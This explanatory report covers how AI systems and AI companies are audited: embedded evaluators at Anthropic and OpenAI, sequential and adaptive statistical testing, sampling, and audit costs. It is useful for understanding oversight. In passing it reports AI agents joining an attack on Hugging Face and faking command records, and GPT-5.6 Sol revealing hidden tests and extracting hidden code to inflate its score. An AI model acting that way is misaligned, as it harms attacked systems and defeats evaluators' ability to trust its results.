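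The levels describe the work an auditor did but have no numerical confidence attached, so a reader can't tell whether an AAL-2 audit would catch a serious problem 60% or 95% of the time. Researchers could begin to measure this by planting problems for auditors to find, as Marks and colleagues did, but that experiment had only four teams and one model, far too few to give a rate for each level.

Brown, who prefers the accountants' existing vocabulary, points out that ISAE 3000 distinguishes more than reasonable and limited assurance. It also separates attestation engagements, in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurements, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. It is useful to know which type an AI audit was, but readers still can't tell from that whether the auditor saw the training data.

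### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their offices in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors.

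| Evaluator and company | Scope | Publication and redaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions. METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
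| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned | Subject to OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

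OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot with Transluce much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning traces from a handful of models and many transcripts from past training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

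Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI. That work may make models safer, but it deserves less weight as an independent check.

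By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could stop Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

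The dispute matters because of the claims Apollo set out to assess. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. An auditor who sees one part of one model's training might disprove this claim by finding such an incentive. But if the auditor finds none, the incentive could still be in another part of that model's training or in another model's. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Assessing it requires records of that use, which training data can't replace.

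METR's arrangement at Anthropic produced the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR had access like an employee's, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR could not investigate everything it had planned to.

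A verifier with access inside a company can also find weaknesses in its safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had found gaps.

### Whether deeper access is worth the secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anyone who can copy a model's weights could leak them, and a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive information, such as how it trains its models. It justified its redactions in November by saying the information could help other developers speed up. If faster AI development is dangerous, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

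Some security measures also give the company influence over its evaluators. For example, Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work in its offices. OpenAI may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but these grounds are broad. Evaluators may also hold back criticism to keep their access. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

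Deeper access can leave readers with less evidence to check for themselves. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, a METR team with much deeper access published conclusions whose best evidence readers could not see, so readers had to rely more on that team's judgment.

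Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers' reliance on auditors is a serious problem while the science is young. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports her argument. In financial auditing, readers can rely on an auditor partly because accountants broadly agree on what an unpaid invoice shows. AI evaluators have no similar agreement about most of the evidence they see inside a company.

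That is a strong argument for publishing more, but not for giving evaluators less access. If METR had stayed outside Anthropic, the redacted evidence would still have been hidden from the public, and no independent group would have seen it. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the security risk, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise it. They also suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it can't replace an outside reader because it belongs to the organisation under review.

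A second evaluator could help more. If two unaffiliated groups separately study the same confidential evidence and reach the same conclusion, readers have less reason to worry that the conclusion depends on one group's judgment. But a second evaluator doubles the number of outside groups that could leak the evidence, so adding one makes most sense for the few conclusions that matter most, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

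## Choosing tests as results arrive and deciding when to stop

An evaluator who spends six weeks inside an AI company usually uses early results to decide what to test next, and stops when the answer seems clear. The fixed-sample formulas don't apply in this case, because they are valid only if the evaluator chose the tests, and how many to run, before starting.

### What a fixed sample wastes

Suppose the clinic's verifier plans to test about 1,940 urgent messages and allow up to 12 misses, but the sorter misses 13 of the first 100. The sorter has already failed, so having the nurses label the other 1,840 messages wouldn't change the result. A fixed sample can also be too small and end just before the evidence becomes convincing.

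Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, measured the amount of unnecessary testing in published results for 206 models that handle both images and text. Someone who needed a model's score only to within 2.5 points could have skipped 80% of the tests. Close comparisons need more tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that comparing two similar models may take almost the whole benchmark.

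### Why peeking causes false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the verifier looks at the results once, and more often with each extra look. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the false alarm rate rises when researchers compare two equally good treatments and stop at the first "significant" difference. The last column gives the stricter level that researchers must use at every look to keep the overall rate at 5%.

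| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Level needed at each look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 looks, the chance of a false alarm is 37%, and someone who never stops looking will eventually get one. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave 37.6% for 100 looks.

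Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers in 33 had analysed their results before the end, most without a rule for when to stop. He also reanalysed a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned to analyse the results five times. At the fifth analysis, the difference between the two drug combinations was significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1.6% level, so Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive.

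Pocock's correction is easy to apply, but the researchers have to choose the number of looks in advance. A verifier who wants to look after every result and stop at any time needs another method.

### Betting against a claim

The verifier can treat testing as a series of bets against the claim, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each test, the verifier bets on the result at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Fair bets make no money on average, so if the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average.

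The verifier can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level once the stake has grown twentyfold, no matter how often the verifier checks the results or when it stops testing. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

Suppose the claim is that the sorter misses at most 1% of urgent messages, and the verifier bets that it misses 5%. After each test, the verifier multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at a 5% miss rate, divided by its probability at 1%. A miss multiplies the stake by 5 (5% / 1%), and a correct answer multiplies it by about 0.96 (95% / 99%). The bet is fair if the true miss rate is 1%, because the average multiplier is then 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (95/99) = 1.

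Three misses multiply the stake by 125. With three misses and 44 correct answers, the stake is 20.4, which is enough to refute the claim. With 45 correct answers, it is 19.5, and the verifier has to continue testing.

| Misses so far | Claim refuted if there have been at most this many correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 83 |
| 5 | 122 |

The verifier can refute the claim sooner when the sorter is worse, after about 13 tests on average if it misses 20% of urgent messages and about 90 if it misses 5%. A fixed test of 137 messages that fails the sorter for four or more misses would catch a sorter that misses 5% of them 92% of the time.

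But if the true rate is 2%, twice the limit, a verifier who keeps betting on 5% will usually lose money and may never refute the claim. The verifier can avoid this by changing the bet as results arrive, for example by betting on 2% once they point that way. The verifier only has to choose each bet before seeing its result.

A shrinking stake doesn't establish that the sorter is good. To pass the sorter, the verifier has to bet against the opposite claim, that the sorter misses 1% or more. The boldest bet is that it never misses. Each correct answer then multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, and one miss reduces the stake to zero. The stake reaches 20 after 299 correct answers in a row, the same number the zero-failure rule requires.

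A more cautious verifier might bet that the sorter misses 0.1%. A miss then only divides the stake by 10. The sorter passes after 332 correct answers if it has no misses, or 586 if it has one. The fixed plan that allowed one miss needed 473 tests, so being able to stop at any time requires about a quarter more tests in this case.

Early stopping also distorts the observed failure rate. If the verifier stops after two misses in seven tests, the observed rate is 29%, but the true rate could easily be 5%. To report a rate, the verifier can bet separately against every possible value and list the values not yet refuted. This list is a confidence sequence, a margin of error that stays valid no matter when the verifier stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses confidence sequences to score a new model without asking it every question in a benchmark.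 *RiLACS* (2021) shows how election officials can use them to check randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough.

Stopping a test early helps little if its results are delayed. If the nurses take a month to label each batch of messages, the clinic may keep using a bad sorter for a month after it has the messages needed to detect the problem.

### Letting the auditor choose where to look

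A skilled auditor also chooses what to test next. If the sorter misses two messages in Spanish, the auditor will want to test more Spanish messages. The results, like those from hand-picked suspicious invoices, are weak evidence of how the sorter handles messages in general.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such a search can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of cases that is large enough to matter, such as 5% of all use, and on which the system performs below a set threshold. The auditor tests two opposing claims, which statisticians call null hypotheses because the aim is to refute them:

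- The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode. An auditor who refutes it has shown that the system has one.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a set budget of tests. If the auditor refutes it, the system has passed this audit.

The auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system performs below the threshold there. If the null hypothesis is true, every large enough group meets the threshold, so the auditor can't expect to profit by switching between groups. If the auditor raises an alarm once the stake has grown twentyfold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the auditor chose the groups.

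The auditor has to use up the budget before testing the auditor's null. Until then, the next group might have the fault, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that no valid method can do better than guessing. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so testing both doesn't raise the overall error rate above 5%.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model that was weak in chemistry. The threshold was 85% correct, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An automated auditor learned from each result which questions the model was likely to get wrong. It found the weakness much more often than auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. When the simulated model had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

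The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold. But it fell below the threshold in 11 of 28 categories, and agreed with the experts only 58% of the time in the worst one. The automated auditor wasn't given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

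Some of these audits needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion because the faults were large. In the most severe simulation, the model got 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right. An auditor who bets that accuracy is 50%, against a threshold of 85%, multiplies the stake by 3.3 with each wrong answer, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to conclude that the model falls below the threshold. Twenty tests would be too few to show that the clinic's sorter meets its 1% limit, whatever the results.

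Test cases that an auditor writes may be harder or stranger than those real users produce, so a fault they reveal may affect far fewer than 5% of uses. The fault is still real, but the auditor can't say how common it is.

### What a failed search shows

In the science experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed a model that had a serious weakness. Their statistics were correct, because the model had passed those audits, but the auditors weren't good at finding faults.

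Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that a pass rules out all failure modes only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find one if it exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. No auditor with a few weeks and a few hundred tests can meet those conditions. At the clinic, an auditor who reads only English might search for a month without finding that the sorter handles Spanish badly.

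A search that finds no problems is some evidence that the system has none, and this evidence is stronger when the auditor is good at finding problems. Readers need to know which groups the auditor searched, how many tests the search used, and how often the same auditor finds deliberately planted faults. Without these details, they can't tell whether the system is excellent or the search was poor.

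### Checking risky cases more often

A verifier who wants to estimate a failure rate can also concentrate on risky cases, but must correct the estimate for oversampling them. The usual approach is stratified sampling, in which the verifier divides the cases into groups (strata) and samples each separately.

Suppose the sorter marks 22,000 messages as non-urgent over six months. Of these, 2,000 are borderline, with scores just below the level for "urgent", and 20,000 look clearly routine. A nurse rereads 1,000 random messages from each group and finds five urgent messages in the borderline sample and one in the routine sample.

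The nurse found six urgent messages in 2,000, which seems to imply 66 in all 22,000. But that is wrong, because the nurse read half of the borderline messages and only a twentieth of the others. Each urgent message has to count for one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30

If the clinic received about 1,300 urgent messages in that time, the sorter missed about 2.3% of them. But two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single message. If the nurse had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 10 misses, or 0.8%, and the sorter would have appeared to meet the 1% limit. When a verifier samples only a small share of a large group, one unexpected result from that group can change the conclusion.

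Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply the same correction to company accounts. Monetary unit sampling already favours large invoices. The paper adds an AI system's prediction of how badly each transaction is misstated, and the auditor stops when the margin of error is narrow enough. The auditor can use reliable predictions to choose which transactions to check. If the predictions' quality is unknown, the auditor chooses by value and uses them only to refine the estimate, and the method gives them less weight if they don't match what the auditor finds. In simulations, accurate predictions reduced the number of transactions to check, while poor ones did little harm. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work.

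*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows why having people label only the cases that an AI judge is unsure about can backfire. If people rarely check the cases that the judge is sure about, each mistake they find there has to count for many cases, as the single routine message did at the clinic. A verifier who is betting must keep every bet small in case such a mistake turns up, so the stake grows slowly even if none does.

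Their method instead checks each case with a probability at least proportional to how far the judge's prediction could overstate the result. They tested it on four updates of language models, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and a benchmark's answer key in place of human labels. Choosing cases by the judge's uncertainty took 9.5 times as many labels as their method on average. Choosing cases at random while still using the judge's predictions in the estimate took only 1.36 times as many. For a verifier without a statistician, random selection with a good judge may therefore be the safer choice.

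### Hiding false claims among true ones

Verifiers often have to check documents as well as systems. A company might use AI to write a safety report containing 80 factual claims, and a reviewer might have time to check five. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies what the reviewer can conclude if all five are true.

Bańka and Chudziak built documents out of claims from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, while unreliable ones also contained a few false or unsupported claims, often two. The reviewer checked a few claims at random and passed the document if all of them were supported. Bańka and Chudziak then lengthened the documents by adding true claims, without changing the number of false ones.

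With two false claims and five checks, the chance that an unreliable document of n claims passes is:

(n − 5)(n − 6) / (n(n − 1))

The table applies their model to documents of four lengths, assuming that half of all documents are reliable. The last column gives the number of checks needed before a passing document is at least 90% likely to be reliable.

| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass five checks | Chance that a passing document is reliable | Checks needed for 90% |
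| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |

At 80 claims, a pass barely improves on the 50% the reviewer started with. Meanwhile, the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved.

A financial auditor's sample doesn't depend on the size of the company because the auditor tolerates errors up to a fixed share of the total. The reviewer wants a document with no false claims at all, so a longer document can require more checks. Two false claims are 20% of a ten-claim document but only 2.5% of an 80-claim one, and rarer errors take more checks to find. When Bańka and Chudziak kept the share of false claims at 20%, lengthening the document from 10 claims to 80 reduced the value of a pass only from 82% to 76%.

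They suggest increasing the number of checks in proportion to the number of claims, or limiting the document's length. A reviewer who can do neither can calculate how much a pass would be worth, then ask for a fuller review or withhold the document. A verifier could also require the company to mark the claims its conclusion depends on, then check all of them. That would make padding less useful, although the company might leave a doubtful claim unmarked.

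The experiment could hardly have come out differently, because random draws from correctly labelled claims have to follow the formula. It didn't test real AI-written documents or reviewers who make mistakes. In a real document, one false claim may lead to others, which would make errors easier to find. Some false claims also matter much more than others.

### How long a finding lasts

The clinic's finding is valid until 30 June at the latest. It expires sooner if the sorter changes or if patients start sending different kinds of messages, for example because the clinic begins to treat children.

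Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of an AI company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as a product's settings and behaviour, and alert the auditors when these move outside the certified limits.

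The rule that a finding lapses when a key assumption fails has precedents in other industries. Holders of information-security certificates must maintain their controls between audits, and aviation firms must apply to amend their approvals when they make significant changes. But nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. Auditing every small update would never end, and a company allowed to decide for itself could call every update small. The auditor and the company can reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of triggers before the first audit.

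Checking an update can require fewer labels than the first check. If versions 3.1 and 3.2 sort 970 of 1,000 messages in the same way, the nurses need to label only the other 30 to learn how the number of misses among the 1,000 changed. Zhou, Xie and Liu use the same shortcut when two versions of a model give identical answers. The 30 labels aren't enough to calculate either version's miss rate, because both versions may miss the same urgent messages among the 970.

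Frequent re-checking also gives a bad system more chances to pass. If the vendor releases 14 updates, all just over the 1% limit, and the verifier tests each one separately at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. A vendor who can keep resubmitting until a version passes will probably succeed, so the verifier should report earlier failures along with the pass, or demand stronger evidence after each failure.

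Between audits, the clinic can monitor some warning signs without labelling any messages. If the sorter normally marks 14% of messages as urgent and the figure suddenly falls to 8%, someone should find out why. A steady figure is less informative, because the sorter could be missing more urgent messages while raising more false alarms.

The clinic could also keep testing a few urgent messages every week and continue the bet that the miss rate is 5%. But a long run of good results would make this bet useless as an alarm. After 299 correct answers, the stake has shrunk to about four millionths, and it would take ten misses in quick succession to reach 20, compared with two for a new bet.

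To solve this, the clinic could divide its stake into twelve parts and start a new bet with one part each month. A single part has to grow 240-fold to reach 20 by itself, which takes four misses with no more than 23 correct answers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues similarly spread their bets over different starting points, because an auditor may need some time to find a fault. The clinic's chance of a false alarm over the whole year is still at most 5%, and if the sorter gets worse in October, its earlier correct answers do much less to mask the decline.

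## What checking costs and how much is worth buying

Re-testing the sorter every month protects patients only as long as the clinic can afford it. Suppose the nurses' and doctor's time to judge one urgent test message costs $50. The table shows the cost of testing against four limits on the miss rate, each at 95% confidence with no misses allowed. The last column shows how long it takes the clinic to receive enough urgent messages for the test, at 50 a week.

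| Highest miss rate allowed | Tests | Cost of labels | Time to receive the messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | $2,950 | Just over a week |
| 1% | 299 | $14,950 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 | 14 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1,497,800 | 11.5 years |

Testing against a limit ten times as strict costs about ten times as much. Extra confidence is cheaper, since going from 95% to 99% at the 1% limit raises the cost only to $22,950. Making sure that good systems usually pass is expensive. The plan of about 1,940 tests, which usually passes a sorter with half the permitted miss rate, costs $97,000.

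### What a verifier pays for

Labels are the main cost at the clinic, but other checks have different main costs. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a list of cost drivers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The list includes technical, legal and social expertise, data creation and labelling, and computing.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a test of hacking skill took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their investigation used a great deal of computing. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages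 and files that the agents had sent one another.

Three people couldn't read all that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI supplied the credits free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered the messages and some experiments. METR took no fee, so the figure includes no salaries. It also leaves out the time of the nine OpenAI researchers the investigators questioned in depth and of the staff who assembled the data.

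Arranging access takes money and time before any testing starts. Brundage and colleagues describe monitored laptops, controlled rooms on the company's premises, and contracts with penalties for leaks. Lawyers and security staff have to set all of this up.

Delay can cost more than the check. A company earns nothing from a product it hasn't released, and patients can't benefit from a good sorter while the clinic waits 14 months for test messages. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) gives a rare example of a price for a more predictable schedule. BSI, a British certification company, planned to charge €4,356 a day to review an AI system's technical documents under the EU's AI Act, or €10,925 a day for a "dedicated" review with more predictable timing. Over the three-day minimum, the dedicated review costs €19,707 more. BSI was still seeking official approval to do this work, so these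 fees don't show what clients were willing to pay.

### Disputed estimates of the total

The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, another commenter, called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both can be right, because a $300,000 audit is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model but could ruin a start-up with two engineers.

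Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of one of the most advanced developers would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. They stress that all these figures are very uncertain. The credits alone for the Hugging Face investigation, which covered only seven questions about one incident, fall within the AAL-1 range.

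Estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act have differed by a factor of ten or more. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the proposed law would cost Europe's economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It took its main figure, a compliance cost of 17%, from a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI, when only about 10% of systems would count as high-risk and bear the main costs. Applying the 17% to only a tenth of the investment would bring the total down to about €3 billion. CEPS considered even the 17% too high for most companies, because they already do some of what the law requires.

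The two sides also disagreed about whether to include the cost of quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller of the think tank ITIF defended including this cost. European Commission staff called including it "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. That may be true of established makers of medical software but not of start-ups.

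The verifier's fee is probably the smaller part of what a newcomer would pay. At BSI's prices, a company with one site that needs five days of quality-system assessment and three days of technical review would pay about €34,300 in the first year, before discounts of 10% to 20% for smaller firms. By CEPS's figures, setting up the quality system from scratch would cost at least five times as much, so cheaper verifiers would save such a company little. Both the estimates and the dispute predate the final text of the Act.

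More recent estimates are also disputed. The European Commission (2025) expected its simplification of rules on AI, cybersecurity and data to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute, called the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings.

### When the next test isn't worth buying

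A verifier can keep adding tests until the next one costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose the clinic's sorter has a 10% chance of being bad. A bad sorter misses 2% of urgent messages, and adopting one would cost $5 million in legal claims and harm to patients. A good sorter never fails a test, so one miss is enough to reject the system.

Without tests, the expected loss is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000. A bad sorter has a 0.98^n chance of passing n tests, so n tests reduce the expected loss to $500,000 × 0.98^n. The next test would catch 2% of the bad sorters that remain, so it is worth $10,000 × 0.98^n.

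| Tests | Cost so far | Expected loss remaining | Value of the next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $66,300 | $1,326 |
| 200 | $10,000 | $8,800 | $176 |
| 263 | $13,150 | $2,500 | $49 |
| 400 | $20,000 | $150 | $3 |

At $50 a test, the verifier should stop after 263. The general formula is:

n = ln(c / (q × L × f)) / ln(1 − f)

Here c is the cost of a test, q is the chance that the system is bad, L is the loss from accepting a bad one, and f is a bad system's failure rate.

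Doubling the loss to $10 million adds only about 34 tests, because every 34 tests halve the chance that a bad sorter goes undetected. Doubling the chance that the sorter is bad, or halving the price of a test, has the same effect. The managers can therefore be quite wrong about the size of the loss and still choose a sensible number of tests.

Mistakes about the failure rate matter more. If a bad sorter misses 0.2% of urgent messages and the loss is still $5 million, the best number of tests rises to 1,497. At 0.02% it is 3,466, which costs $173,300 and still leaves half of the original expected loss. Below 0.01%, even the first test is worth less than $50, so the best number is zero. The clinic would still face an expected loss of $500,000 and should spend its money on another safeguard, such as a nurse who rereads the messages marked non-urgent.

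The right number of tests also depends on whose losses count. A vendor that would bear only a tenth of the $5 million loss would stop after 149 tests. The expected loss to everyone would then be about $24,600, ten times the expected loss after 263 tests. This is a reason to let a regulator, or the people at risk, decide how much testing to do.

### What the model leaves out

Systems that are good enough still make mistakes. A good sorter that misses 0.5% of urgent messages would fail the 263-test plan, which allows no misses, 73% of the time. If each false rejection costs the clinic $100,000 in extra nursing time, the best number of tests under that rule falls from 263 to about 188. A larger test that allows a few misses may do better.

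Developers can also adapt to the test. If a vendor trains a bad sorter on messages like the verifier's, it might miss only 0.2% of the test messages while still missing 2% of real ones. The 263 tests would then catch the sorter 41% of the time instead of more than 99%.

Sometimes the AI system finds the shortcut by itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. The model sometimes used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden code with information about the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these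 a robust measurement.

### Ways to spend less

Suppose a health service uses 100 AI systems. Testing them all against a 0.1% limit costs about $15 million at $50 a test. If only ten could cause serious harm and the other 90 are tested against a 1% limit, the cost falls to $2.8 million. One commenter told NTIA that tiered auditing could reduce costs this way, and Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to AI developers.

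The weakness is that someone has to judge a system's risk before testing it. The vendor of a high-risk system saves $134,800 by getting it into the lower tier, so it has a reason to understate the risks. A system's use can also change. A clinic might buy a system to sort appointment requests and later let patients use it to report symptoms.

A verifier can also rely on the developer's own tests after repeating a sample of them. If the vendor has already labelled 2,995 messages, relabelling 299 costs $14,950 instead of $149,750. This works well for detecting careless or widely falsified labels, but it can miss a few false ones. If the sorter missed three messages and the vendor recorded all three as correct, the sample has only a 27% chance of including any of them, although a single miss would have changed the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits based on samples can overlook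 long-running concealment and systems that the company never disclosed. Repeating a test also can't show that the developer chose the wrong test.

Sharing a test suite spreads its cost. If 50 clinics split the bill for 2,995 labelled messages at $50 per message, each clinic pays $2,995. But one clinic's patients may write differently from another's, and any mistake in the labels affects all 50 results. A vendor also gains more by training on a shared suite, and a leak spoils the test for every clinic.

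Secure test environments can reduce the risk of leaks by hiding the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in production. OpenMined also suggested to NTIA that auditors run specific queries on a company's data instead of receiving all of it. This reduces the cost of protecting the data, but an auditor who sees only the results is less likely to notice something they hadn't thought to look for.

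AI assistants made it possible to do the Hugging Face investigation in six days, but they were also one of its main weaknesses. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight what mattered most. Wijk and colleagues found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time and expected that others remained. In one search, the assistants found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, but missed several more, including fakes by the agent that had started the main message board.

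The assistants also had a possible conflict of interest. They mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in a summary of the full report that this model accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. A verifier could use a different company's model and plant known problems in the data to measure how many the assistants find. Both steps would take more time, which the investigators lacked.

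### Catching cheats with random inspections

An inspector doesn't need to visit everyone if the risk of a visit is enough to keep people honest. For someone who cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a vendor can save $149,750 by inventing its test results. If a regulator inspects one vendor in five each year and always recognises invented results, the penalty has to exceed $748,750 to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors recognise them only half the time, the chance of being caught falls to 10% and the penalty has to be about $1.5 million. Regulators can therefore improve inspections instead of doing more of them. Rewards for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues propose for the highest levels of assurance, also raise the chance of being caught without adding inspections.

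Raising a penalty adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the vendor can pay. A vendor with $500,000 to lose can't pay $1.5 million, so the chance of catching it would have to exceed 30% to deter it. Losing its licence or customers may worry such a vendor more than a fine. Inspections also have to be hard to predict, because a company that knows the date can prepare. Deterrence affects only deliberate cheating, since a vendor that mistakenly believes its sorter is good has no reason to change anything until someone tests it.

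The same reasoning applies to verifiers, who can save money by skipping tests and please their clients by reporting good results. The best evidence on how to deter this comes from a study of polluting factories in India.

### Who pays the verifier

From 1996, the state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper were that auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

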